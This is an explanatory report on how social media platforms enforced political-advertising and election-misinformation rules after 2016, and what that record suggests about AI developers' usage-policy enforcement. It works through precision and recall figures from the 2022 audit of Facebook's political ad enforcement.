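# What social media election policies teach about enforcing AI usage policies

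## What are platform election policies and AI usage policies?

Social media platforms publish election policies, which cover political advertising, false claims about voting and related content. AI developers publish usage policies, which many companies call acceptable use policies, setting out what people may and may not use their models for. These policies cover many topics, including politics and elections.

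Social media platforms had been writing election policies for years before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its plans for the 2024 elections on January 15 of that year. OpenAI (2024) barred people from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying "until we know more" about how well its tools work for personalized persuasion. It also banned chatbots that pose as candidates and applications that discourage voting. CNN's Brian Fung compared these rules with those of the social media companies in *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It’s been tried before*. He wrote that much larger firms with large election integrity teams had often struggled to enforce their own rules, and he expected OpenAI to fare no better. Without federal regulation, he wrote, the public had to take the companies at their word.

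Fung's paraphrase of the ban was broader than OpenAI's wording. He wrote that politicians and their campaigns could not use the company's tools at all, whereas OpenAI's post prohibited building applications for campaigning. A campaign worker who asked ChatGPT to tidy up an internal memo would have broken Fung's version of the rule but probably not OpenAI's. To judge whether a company enforces a rule of this kind, people first need to know what the rule covers, and the company decides that.

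### What makes the rules voluntary

Users have little choice about these policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Kevin Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 AI developers, explains that developers make their restrictions binding by writing them into terms of service or a model's license. The policies are voluntary for the company, which decides what the terms mean, who has broken them and when to rewrite them.

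Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, counts an ad as political if it comes from or concerns a candidate, political figure or party. It also covers ads about any election or referendum, including simple reminders to vote, and ads about a "social issue" in the place where they run. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines "political campaigning" as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale, so a campaign may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver.

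The company also decides how its rules apply, and it can make exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it may exempt specific partners from some restrictions case by case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain government customers if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Klyman saw a problem with such private arrangements, because the company and its client know what the model is doing, while regulators and the public may assume they can tell from the published policy.

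OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen dated revisions to its usage policies between February 2021 and October 2026. Some changed enforcement as well as wording. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Anthropic has loosened its rule on political uses after users said that a blanket approach was getting in the way of policy research and civic education.

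US law gives platforms a lot of room to do all this. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) traces their freedom to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives online services broad immunity from liability for what their users post. Earlier court decisions had suggested that a service that exercised editorial discretion over offensive posts might become liable for defamation in them, which discouraged services from moderating. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to encourage moderation by removing that deterrent.

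The First Amendment also protects platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited content moderation, the US Supreme Court majority treated a platform's choices about ranking, labeling and removing posts in its main feed as protected editorial judgment. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law, but said Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against moderation of those feeds. The ruling did not settle whether chatbots have the same protection.

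Governments have asked somewhat more of AI developers, at least on paper. According to Klyman, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. Chinese rules from 2023 go further by requiring providers to act against illegal uses, for instance by issuing warnings or suspending service.

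Companies have several reasons to write rules that the law doesn't require. Klonick interviewed former platform executives and found that platforms were motivated by a belief in American free speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility, and the commercial need for a place where users want to spend time. For AI developers, Klyman adds protection against legal liability and a way to compete, since some companies advertise their restrictions and others advertise the lack of them. The rules depend on these motives, which can all weaken or change direction.

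### How a platform enforces its policy

Suppose a group wants to run a Facebook ad against a local ballot measure. Under Meta's published procedures, in countries where Meta requires it, the group must first complete an authorization process and attach a verified "Paid for by" disclaimer naming whoever is responsible for the ad. The system thus starts by relying on advertisers to declare their own political ads, and much of what follows exists to catch those who don't.

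Review then starts automatically, before the ad runs. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the company relies mainly on automated tools, with human review in some instances, and usually finishes within 24 hours. The tools may check the ad's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the web page it links to. If Meta decides that an ad without a disclaimer is political, it rejects the ad.

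Automated systems may flag an undeclared ad while it is live, or a user may report it. If Meta finds that the ad needed a disclaimer, it takes the ad down and adds it to the Ad Library, a public archive that keeps political ads for seven years, along with a spending range and information about who saw them. Meta may also restrict the advertiser's account. The advertiser can edit the ad and resubmit it as a new one, or ask for another review. Meta acknowledges that its process may not detect every violation.

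Platforms enforce their rules slightly differently for organic content (posts that users publish without paying for distribution) because no one has to submit a post for approval. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, software removes a large amount of violating material, often before anyone has seen it, and passes uncertain cases to human reviewers, who can escalate hard ones to specialists. Removal is the harshest outcome. Meta's *Taking action* lists two milder ones, reducing a post's distribution and attaching a warning (or, in the United States, letting other users add context). A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body, as Meta's *Oversight Board* page explains.

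### How an AI developer enforces its policy

An AI developer starts enforcement earlier, with the model itself. Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which binds the user, from a model behavior policy, which governs what the model will do. Developers enforce much of the usage policy through the model behavior policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) covers the whole enforcement sequence. As a hypothetical example, someone asks Claude for 500 text messages impersonating the county election office and telling voters that their polling place has moved.

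Anthropic tries to train Claude to refuse harmful requests like this one before users can send them. Its policy staff work with the teams that handle fine-tuning, a later stage of training that shapes the model's behavior. Before release, the company also tests the model on clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading.

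If it hasn't, a second layer may catch the request: classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, which monitor the conversation as it happens. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, and each one looks for a particular kind of violation. When one detects a likely problem, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing guidance that a model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer entirely. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a comparable mix of classifiers, blocklists and other automated detection, along with user reports and human review of flagged material.

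Companies can also act on a user's account. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones, and it accepts appeals. It also imposes temporary safety suspensions, which limit access without permanently closing the account.

Some abuse looks harmless when each message is read alone. A fake grassroots campaign may consist of thousands of short, mild comments, none of which a classifier would flag. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for signs of abuse across an account. A threat intelligence team investigates the worst cases, compares activity on Claude with outside data, and publishes some of its findings in threat reports.

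The two sequences share many parts but act on different things. A platform reviews a finished ad along with its target audience and destination page, while an AI developer sees a request and often has to guess how the output will be used. A request for an attack ad might come from a campaign, a novelist or a civics class, and the model may be unable to tell which. A developer's ability to enforce its policy also depends on how people access the model. Klyman compares enforcement through a developer's own online interface to content moderation on social media, but considers strict enforcement nearly impossible once people run a model on their own machines. Of the 30 developers in his survey, 12 had released the weights of their flagship models, the numerical parameters people need to run a model themselves.

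### How to count the errors

Every stage of both sequences involves sorting, which can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an item that the system wrongly treats as falling under a rule. A false negative is an item that falls under the rule but that the system misses. In an invented batch of 100 ads, 20 are political. The platform's software flags 16 ads as political, 12 of them correctly, so there are 4 false positives and 8 false negatives.

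| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not political | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The system produced 4 false positives and 8 false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag, here 12/16, or 75%. Recall is the share of items the system should have flagged that it actually flagged, here 12/20, or 60%.

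The software sorted 88 of the 100 ads correctly but missed 8 of the 20 political ads. Software that never flagged anything would have sorted 80 correctly. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging how well software applies a rule that covers a minority of items.

Improving one measure also tends to worsen the other. If the platform set its software to flag more ads, it might flag 40 and catch 18 of the 20 political ones. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 45%, and 22 ordinary advertisers would now face demands for a political disclaimer. The company chooses how to balance the two kinds of error. False positives burden a shop or a charity whose ad has nothing to do with an election, while false negatives leave voters looking at a political ad without knowing who paid for it.

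Precision is also easier for outsiders to check than recall. A researcher can estimate precision by reading the ads a platform flagged, but estimating recall also requires the unflagged ads, or at least a fair sample of them.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of the company's models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for ordinary campaign content. Answering a harmful request is a false negative and refusing a legitimate one is a false positive, so the tests can detect both kinds of error. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, which lowers precision. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that a classifier catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 11 requests, 10 of them legitimate. A company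 that closed accounts based on those flags would mostly punish the wrong people, which is one reason to use milder responses and human review before closing accounts.

### Three questions for both records

Error rates partly show whether the company enforces the rule as written. The company also has to apply the rule to everyone alike, because software with excellent precision and recall is of limited use if managers exempt the accounts that matter most.

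Outsiders may be unable to tell how a company enforces its policies. Klonick recounts that in July 2016, live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile vanished from Facebook while it was streaming. It came back a few hours later with a warning about graphic content. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" without giving details, so the public could not know whether a malfunction, a moderator's mistake or a rule had caused the removal. AI developers had disclosed even less when Klyman wrote. He cited a 2023 review of ten leading developers, which found that all of them published their restrictions but only three disclosed how they enforced them. He contrasted this with the regular transparency reports of social media companies.

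OpenAI described its ban on political campaigning as provisional when it announced it, yet the policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 still prohibits political campaigning. Keeping that phrase in the policy is weak evidence that the rule will last, because the company can redefine the phrase on a help page or cut the staff who enforce it.

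## What political rules did the platforms adopt after 2016?

The large social media companies wrote most of their election policies between 2017 and 2020. Pressure on them grew in September 2017, when Facebook's chief security officer disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017 (Stamos, 2017). Most of the ads dealt with race, immigration, gun rights or LGBT issues and didn't mention the presidential election, voting or a candidate. They took positions across the political spectrum.

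The platforms therefore had to choose between a rule limited to election ads, which would have missed most of the ads that had caused the alarm, and a rule broad enough to cover those ads, which would also have covered charities, activists and some ordinary businesses.

Executives testified before Congress on October 31, 2017, and were scheduled for two more hearings the next day (The Washington Times, 2017). Facebook's general counsel gave the Senate Intelligence Committee fuller figures in *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (Stretch, 2017). He attributed the ads to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, and estimated that 11.4 million people in the United States had seen at least one. Half of the ads cost less than $3, and about a quarter never reached anyone. Google found much less paid activity. eWeek reported that two accounts linked to the same organization had spent $4,700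 on Google ads.

Three senators had already introduced the Honest Ads Act, which Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Klobuchar, McCain Introduce Legislation to Improve National Security* (2017) presented as a way to put online political ads under the same rules as ads on television and radio. The bill would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors to keep a public file on every buyer who spent more than $500 on political ads, and to make reasonable efforts to stop foreigners from buying such ads. Congress had not passed it by May 2019, when Warner and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it with Lindsey Graham (Senator Mark Warner, 2019).

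Stretch told the senators that Facebook welcomed a discussion of new laws, but he added, "we aren't waiting for legislation." The company then built a voluntary system much like the one in the bill.

### Facebook's disclosure system

Facebook's first plan was narrow. *Update on Our Advertising Transparency and Authenticity Efforts* (Goldman, 2017) promised identity checks and a public archive for ads about US federal elections. Few of the Russian ads would have fit that description. They had broken Facebook's rules because they were run from fake accounts. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of policy and communications, acknowledged in a post that October that most of them could have stayed up if real people had run them under their own names.

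In April 2018 Facebook expanded the plan to require the identity check for "issue ads," meaning ads about political topics under debate across the country (Goldman and Himel, 2018, *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent*). The system started in the United States on May 24. *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (Facebook, 2018), the transcript of a press call that day, gives the most detailed account of how the company meant it to work. The steps were largely those that Meta still follows: the identity check, the advertiser's own declaration, the "Paid for by" line, automated review, and the seven-year archive. As part of the identity check, advertisers had to enter a code that Facebook sent by mail.

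Self-declaration saved Facebook a lot of work, but the company still planned to hire 3,000 to 4,000 more people to review ads alongside its software. Users could also report undeclared ads. Rob Leathern, who led the product, said that a report alone would not decide a case, since people might report ads just for supporting the other side. An advertiser caught running an undeclared political ad could not run political ads until it passed the identity check. It could then run the ad again, and the archive would hold both the rejected ad and the new one.

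Facebook decided to keep each ad in the archive for seven years so that the archive would cover a full six-year Senate term. *Making Advertising Transparent* (Kulkarni and Schiff, 2018) reports that the archive held more than a million ads by October 2018. That month the company added a weekly summary of spending by advertiser (Facebook, *Introducing the Ad Archive Report*, 2018) and opened the archive to anyone. It renamed the archive the Ad Library in 2019. In a 2025 note added to *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (Leathern, 2018), the company announced that the first ads would begin to leave the library on May 24 of that year, when their seven years were up.

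Senator Mark Warner's *Section by Section* summary of the Honest Ads Act lets readers compare the file the bill would have required with the one Facebook built.

| | Honest Ads Act | Facebook's archive in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Description of the people the ad targets | Age, gender and location of the people who saw the ad |
| Price | Average rate charged | Range of spending |
| Payer | Contact details of the true purchaser | Name in the "Paid for by" line |
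| Retention | At least four years | Seven years |

Facebook kept its records for longer but revealed less about the payer. On the press call, a reporter asked about political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) whose names mean nothing to voters. Katie Harbath, who helped lead Facebook's elections work, answered that the archive would let journalists, watchdogs and regulators find out who was behind them. Facebook checked the identity of the person placing the ad but left outsiders to trace the money.

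The audience figures were similarly incomplete, showing who had seen an ad but not whom the advertiser had tried to reach. Leathern argued that the actual audience was a better guide to an ad's impact than the advertiser's intentions. That is reasonable if the question is who saw a message, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a campaign singled out, say, people interested in gun rights. Facebook added targeting information in July 2022, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a timeline of platform rules. Google and Twitter had opened their own ad libraries in the summer of 2018, and by late 2019 Google's included information on targeting.

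### What counts as a social issue

Facebook's staff first looked to existing and proposed laws for a definition of issue ads. The Honest Ads Act covered messages about "any political matter of national importance," as quoted in Free Press' *The 'Honest Ads Act' Would Help Expose the Special Interests* (2017). Harbath said on the press call that Facebook needed something more specific to enforce. The company drew up a list of 20 issues, including health, civil rights and public infrastructure, with help from the Comparative Agendas Project, a research group that classifies government policy by topic.

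The list named topics, but an ad can touch on a topic without being political, so Meta (formerly Facebook) also has a general definition. Femia (2025) reported for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it covers "sensitive topics that are heavily debated" and that could sway an election or bear on legislation.

Harbath used pairs of examples to explain which ads needed a disclaimer. An ad with a view on student loan policy needed one, while a university's ad for new students did not. An ad supporting shorter prison sentences needed one, while an ad for the new season of a true-crime show did not. The ads in each pair are easy to tell apart because one argues for a policy and the other sells something.

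Many ads both promote a product and take a side on a political issue. Suppose a streaming service advertises a documentary about people serving long sentences for minor drug crimes, with the line "They should be home by now." The service is promoting a program, but the line takes a side on sentencing. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the ad needs a disclaimer.

The second hard case actually happened. Engadget's *Twitter's political ad ban will also curb ads for hot-button issues* (2019) noted that Facebook had blocked innocuous ads with LGBT themes because of its approach to issue ads. Civil rights was on the list of issues, and Russian ads had used LGBT matters to stir up conflict, so there was some reason for a system built in response to those ads to flag LGBT themes. But whether one of these ads is political depends on what people are being asked to think or do, which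 a search for sensitive words can't determine.

Advertisers also had few ways to predict a decision. When a reporter asked whether Facebook would publish its reviewers' instructions and training materials, Leathern said the company would consider it but worried that bad actors would use them to get around the rules.

News organizations often pay to promote stories about candidates and contested issues. At launch, Facebook required them to go through the same process as other advertisers. Meta now exempts news publishers that it has identified. The exemption keeps their reporting from being treated as advocacy, but Meta has to decide which advertisers are news publishers.

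### Google's targeting limits and Twitter's ban

Facebook let political advertisers make almost any claim to almost any audience, as long as they gave a name. Twitter announced stricter rules in October 2019, and Google announced its own the following month.

Google restricted how campaigns could target ads. It had let verified US advertisers use public voter records and broad political leanings, but *An update on our political ads policy* limited targeting to age, gender and location down to the postal code. Campaigns could still place ads next to particular content, such as an article about the economy. Google argued that more people would then see each election ad and be able to discuss it, as with television and newspaper ads.

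Google could enforce much of this rule by removing options from a menu, without judging what an ad claimed. It still had to identify election ads, but its definition was narrower than Facebook's. Google's *Update to policy on election advertising in the United States (November 2019)* (2019) added state candidates and officeholders, political parties and state ballot measures to a category that had covered federal elections. A reviewer can more easily check whether an ad names a governor than whether it concerns a heavily debated topic. But the definition excludes an ad on immigration that names no politician, party or ballot measure, and many of the Russian ads had been of that type.

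Google also clarified that its existing ban on false claims covered lies about voting, such as that people could vote by text message. It expected to act against very few political ads, because "no one can sensibly adjudicate every political claim, counterclaim, and insinuation."

Twitter (now X) went furthest by banning political ads. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced the ban on October 30, 2019, and the company published the rules on November 15, a week before they took effect. Advertising Law Updates' *Twitter Releases New Global Political Advertising Policy* (2019) quotes the company's reason: "political message reach should be earned, not bought." TikTok also banned political ads in October 2019.

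Facebook executives criticized the ban. That October, according to Pitt Cyber's timeline, Mark Zuckerberg argued that banning political ads would favor incumbents, who are already well known. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s The Major Exception To Twitter’s Political Ad Ban* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that a ban would also hold back activists and labor groups.

Twitter's total ban on political ads still required it to decide which ads were political, even though a ban, unlike a disclosure system, has no forms to check or archive to maintain. It counted any ad that referred to a candidate, party, official, election, ballot measure, law, regulation or court ruling. Candidates, parties and officials could not run even non-political ads, according to MPR News' *Twitter details political ads ban, issue ads allowed* (2019).

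Issue ads were harder to write rules for. Before the rules came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Twitter would take ads from fossil fuel companies while rejecting ads from groups fighting climate change. The Environmental Defense Fund made the same objection in a letter to Dorsey, published in Pooley's *EDF Urges Twitter to Create Level Playing Field on Issues*. Twitter responded by creating a middle category of "cause-based" ads. Advertisers certified by Twitter could raise awareness of causes such as the environment, but Fortune (2019) reported that they could not argue for a political or regulatory outcome. They also could not target the ads more narrowly than a state, province or region, or use keywords such as "liberal" to select audiences.

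AdExchanger's *Twitter Unveils Its Political Ad Ban Policy* gave examples of what the ban would allow and prohibit. A charity could apparently run an ad expressing skepticism about climate change, as long as it didn't tell people to take a specific action. A news publisher could promote factual reporting that reflected badly on President Trump, but not an opinion piece. A certified advertiser could not link to the website of a group covered by the ban. Del Harvey, Twitter's head of trust and safety, conceded on a press call that some areas would be subjective and that the company was "absolutely going to make mistakes."

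The middle category reduced the imbalance that Warren had described but couldn't remove it. An oil company could pay to praise its own clean energy investments, while a climate group could not pay to ask for support for a carbon tax. *Twitter's Big Oil ad loophole* (Atkin, 2021) found that Twitter had also let oil companies and their trade groups run ads that broke the ban while President Biden was issuing orders on fossil fuels.

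Mistakes also had different consequences under the two systems. A charity whose ad was wrongly classed as political could still run it on Facebook after proving its identity and adding a disclaimer, which could take days, but could not run it on Twitter. When a political ad went undetected, Facebook users didn't learn who had paid for it, while on Twitter the advertiser could reach people through paid ads, which opponents who followed the rules could not do.

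In 2020 Facebook and Google added temporary bans of their own. Facebook refused new political ads in the last week of the US campaign and all political ads for a time after the polls closed. Google also halted election ads after polling day. The dates were clear, but both companies still relied on their earlier definitions to decide which ads the bans covered.

### Rules for unpaid posts

None of these advertising rules applied to unpaid posts, though the Russian operation had reached most of its audience through them. Stretch estimated that 126 million people might have received the operation's unpaid posts, about eleven times as many as had seen its ads. Still, the posts made up only about one in every 23,000 items that Americans saw in Facebook's News Feed.

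The platforms began with rules against lies about how to vote. Pitt Cyber's timeline shows that Facebook expanded its rules on false voting information in October 2018 and again a year later, and that Twitter rewrote its "civic integrity" policy in May 2020. According to States United's *Social Media Policies*, a later compilation of platform rules, Meta prohibits false information about the date, place and time of an election, who can vote and how, and whether a vote will count.

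Reviewers can check many of these claims against an official source, such as an election office's website for the date of an election. Other claims depend on where the reader lives. "Your mail ballot won't count if it arrives after Election Day" is true in some US states and false in others, so a reviewer may need to know who the post is meant for.

In October 2020, Twitter and Facebook prepared for candidates who might declare victory too soon, because many Americans were expected to vote by mail and the count was likely to be slow. A candidate's claim to have won can be unfounded when it is made and still prove correct once more votes are counted. To enforce a rule against premature claims, a platform needs to choose whose announcement of the result it will treat as final.

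The next rules covered claims of fraud. In December 2020 YouTube began removing videos posted after December 9 that falsely alleged widespread fraud in that year's presidential election. This rule was much broader than a ban on false polling dates, because it covered arguments about a past election that many politicians and voters were still making. YouTube made the rule manageable by limiting it to particular elections with certified results, which reviewers could compare with a video's claims. Reviewers still had to distinguish a false allegation of widespread fraud from a report of a real error in one county.

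Platforms responded to different violations in different ways. They tended to remove false instructions on how to vote, which could make someone lose their vote before a correction reached them. They preferred to label early claims of victory, and in 2020 both Facebook and Twitter attached extra information to such posts. According to States United, TikTok's policy makes unconfirmed claims of victory ineligible for recommendation, so followers can see them but the app doesn't recommend them to other users. In October 2020, Twitter combined labels with limits on distribution by restricting how users could share posts it had labeled as misleading.

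Milder responses reduce the harm done by a wrong decision, but someone still has to make that decision. Facebook avoided this in July 2020 when it started labeling all posts about voting with a link to reliable information. Its software had to recognize only the subject of a post, so no one had to judge whether the post was true. But an accurate reminder to register got the same label as a lie about mail ballots, so the label didn't help readers tell true posts from false ones.

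### Rules that applied only in some countries

Twitter's ban on political ads applied worldwide from the start, and Google extended its targeting limits from the United Kingdom to the European Union and then to the rest of the world by January 2020. Other rules covered fewer countries. Google's ad library covered only the United States, the European Union and India in November 2019. Facebook's identity check began in the United States, and Meta still requires it only in countries it designates.

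Protections in Meta's advertising policy vary by country. The company bans ads that discourage voting or question the legitimacy of an upcoming election in the United States, Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico and the United Kingdom. An earlier version of the policy said only that the ban applied in "certain regions," so advertisers and voters had to guess which ones. YouTube's rule on past elections was also selective. By August 2023 it covered one German election and three Brazilian ones, but no longer covered the American election that had prompted it.

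Local law accounts for some of the differences. Meta doesn't accept ads about state and local elections in Washington State. In October 2025, Sours (2025), in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics from Running*, blamed new EU transparency rules for Meta's decision to stop carrying political ads in the European Union. The only exception is for election authorities giving practical information about voting. The ban uses the same broad categories as Meta's disclosure system, including social issues, so an advertiser in France whose ad falls into one of them can no longer fix the problem by adding a disclaimer.

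## How accurately were the political advertising rules enforced?

Researchers have measured Facebook's enforcement far more closely than any other platform's, mainly because Facebook published more data. Facebook's ad archive listed 126,000 pages that had run political ads when a team at New York University studied it in 2018 and 2019. Twitter's archive listed a few hundred advertisers and Google's left out issue ads, according to NYU's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*. Most known error rates are therefore for Facebook, though its competitors may have made as many mistakes.

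The largest study, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), examined 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Facebook pages. The ads ran between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included elections in the United States and Brazil. Facebook missed most of the undeclared political ads that the researchers could identify, and most of the ads it flagged were not political. But Facebook seldom had to decide whether an ad was political, because advertisers declared the great majority of political ads themselves.

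### How the researchers found the errors

Facebook let researchers search its archive automatically, but the search returned only ads that the advertiser or Facebook had already identified as political, so researchers could not use it to find the ones Facebook had missed. The Ad Library's website also displayed non-political ads, but only while they were running. Le Pochat and colleagues therefore wrote software that visited the site about once a day and copied every active ad from pages that had recently run at least one known political ad. Fourteen days after first copying an ad, the software checked whether Facebook had since marked it as political.

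Facebook had marked 72,678 undeclared ads in this way and taken them down. To estimate how many of these decisions were correct, three of the researchers read a random sample of 300, all from US advertisers. They applied Facebook's definition of a political ad as closely as they could, rather than their own. They judged 65 of the ads political and 166 non-political, and could not agree on the other 69.

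Of the 166 mistakes, 73 were ads for ordinary products or services, and the researchers saw no obvious reason why Facebook had flagged them. *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*, a collection from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group that worked on the audit, includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's invitation to look at its new models. Another 42 mistakes concerned COVID-19 or health, where it was less clear whether Facebook's definition applied. Only six ads seemed to have been flagged because of a simple word match, such as one for a shop called Mayors.

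The researchers needed a different method to count missed political ads, since nobody could read millions of unflagged ads. Facebook requires candidates, parties and other political figures to declare every ad they run, whatever its content, so the researchers looked for undeclared ads from clearly political advertisers. They identified these advertisers from official registers, curated lists and the categories pages had chosen for themselves. They found 116,963 ads from those pages that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had identified as political.

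### Precision and recall

The researchers applied the error rate from their sample, about 55%, to all 72,678 ads that Facebook had marked. This gave the following estimates for ads that advertisers had not declared.

| | Facebook marked as political | Facebook did not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | about 29.5 million |

Precision is 32,487 / (32,487 + 40,191), or 0.45, so fewer than half of the ads that Facebook marked were political. Recall is 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963), or 0.22, so Facebook marked only about one in five of the undeclared political ads that the researchers knew of. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* on the audit combines both kinds of error and reports that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political.

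That percentage leaves out the 29.5 million ads that Facebook rightly ignored. Facebook wrongly marked only about 0.14% of the non-political ads. But non-political ads outnumbered undeclared political ads by about 200 to 1, so even this low error rate produced more false positives than correct detections.

For ads that were already running, the precision of 0.45 and the recall of 0.22 are probably both too high. The precision figure counts the 69 disputed ads in the sample as correct detections. If all of them were mistakes, precision would fall to 0.22 and recall to 0.12. The recall figure also combines correct detections from every kind of page with misses from only the clearly political ones. On clearly political pages, Facebook marked 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%. These should have been the easiest ads to catch, since Facebook only needed to know who was advertising.

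### Most advertisers declared their ads

The precision and recall figures exclude the roughly 4.1 million ads that advertisers declared as political. Adding the undeclared political ads brings the total to about 4.27 million. Advertisers declared 96.5% of these, and Facebook caught 0.8% and missed 2.7%. The declarations were mostly appropriate. In a random sample of 300 declared ads, the researchers judged 275 to be political and only 10 to be clearly non-political.

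The disclosure rule therefore covered most of the political ads that the researchers could identify, but because advertisers cooperated. Advertisers who wanted to hide could do so much more easily than the 96.5% figure suggests. Once an undeclared ad from a clearly political page was running, Facebook had about a one in 20 chance of marking it within two weeks.

Advertisers could also make false declarations about who paid for an ad. Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy studied the archive from May 2018 to June 2019 for *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*. They found that Facebook did little to stop advertisers from entering inaccurate "Paid for by" lines. After they reported the problem to Facebook, a Vice reporter was still able to buy ads that falsely named US Senate candidates as the payers. In a sample of 330 lines, 77% followed Facebook's rules. Most of the others merely contained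 extra information, but about 3% obscured the payer's name or left it out.

Edelson and colleagues also found 16 groups of pages that posed as separate communities while running the same political content. One group of 23 pages included "Our Part Of Ohio", "Union Patriots" and a page aimed at Black women. Each page named itself as the payer, so readers could not tell the campaigns were connected. Le Pochat and colleagues would have counted ads like these as correctly declared, because they checked whether an ad was political and not whether its "Paid for by" line was true.

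### Errors that the researchers could not count

Le Pochat and colleagues could study only ads that had passed Facebook's first review, because ads rejected before they run never appear in the Ad Library. They cite a Facebook report that the company rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March 1 and Election Day in 2020 because the advertisers had not completed the authorization process. If just one in ten was a genuine political ad, Facebook stopped 330,000 of them, far more than the researchers found it had missed worldwide. However, the total may count the same ad several times, since an advertiser could resubmit a rejected ad until it passed, and some rejections may have been mistakes.

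The false positive estimate is based on 300 ads from the United States, where its margin of error is 5.6 percentage points. The researchers had to assume that the same rate applied in every other country. They suspected that Facebook did worse abroad but did not test this.

The researchers also did not count undeclared ads from charities, businesses and advocacy groups, whose ads Facebook has to judge one by one. *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (Sosnovik and Goga, 2021) gives some idea of how many there might be. The study analyzed 54,600 Facebook ads that volunteers had labeled as political or non-political without instructions. Advertisers had failed to declare 4% of the ads that every volunteer labeled political, and 26% of the ads that only a minority labeled political.

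Not all of that 26% should be counted as violations. At least one volunteer disagreed with the others on more than half of the ads in the collection, mostly because people had different ideas about which social issues were political. Even three specialists using Facebook's own wording could not agree on 23% of the flagged ads they read. An exact miss rate for these ads would require a definition that people could apply consistently.

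Facebook identified another 49,263 ads as political after the audit's 14-day window, probably after they had stopped running. These late decisions added the ads to the public archive but did not help the people who had already seen them. The researchers' software also missed about a quarter of the political ads that the archive later listed. Some had run too briefly to be captured, and the website stopped loading ads after the first 7,800 from any one page.

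### The gap between countries

Facebook missed 0.85% of the ads that US advertisers ran from pages they had categorized as political. Cybersecurity for Democracy puts the figure at 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia. So almost half of the ads from these pages in Malaysia ran without a disclosure of who paid for them, and disappeared from the archive when they ended.

The miss rate was about 50 times lower in the United States because advertisers there declared a larger share of their political ads. Declared ads count toward the total, so the miss rate depends on how many advertisers followed the rule as well as on how many violations Facebook caught. Facebook was no better at catching undeclared ads in the United States. Among those from clearly political pages, it caught 416 of 11,356, or 3.7%, compared with about 5% in the rest of the world.

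Facebook may still deserve some credit for those declarations. It had required them in the United States since 2018, longer than in many other countries, and a stricter first review could have taught American advertisers to comply.

Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that Facebook's software may have worked less well in some languages or failed to recognize topics sensitive only locally. They also note that attention to current elections and differences between the pages could have affected the results, so they could not identify a single cause. Facebook also missed ads it could have identified without understanding their language. In Brazil's 2020 municipal elections, it missed 1.57% of ads from candidates and parties who had supplied tax numbers that it could have checked against an official list.

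### Repeat violators and the 2020 ad ban

When Facebook caught a running ad, the median ad had been active for less than two days. But people had already seen the detected ads at least 2.1 billion times, and advertisers had spent at least $12.2 million on them.

Advertisers often changed little after losing an ad. Le Pochat and colleagues followed the 75 pages with the most detected ads. Only 22 began to declare a larger share of their ads, and 12 of those soon declared less again. Another 48 continued to declare almost none of their ads, including 39 pages that republished news. The other five had declared their ads until the US election and then stopped. All 75 continued to advertise. Facebook had told Edelson and colleagues that it enforced the rule ad by ad, which helps explain why repeat violations had so few consequences.

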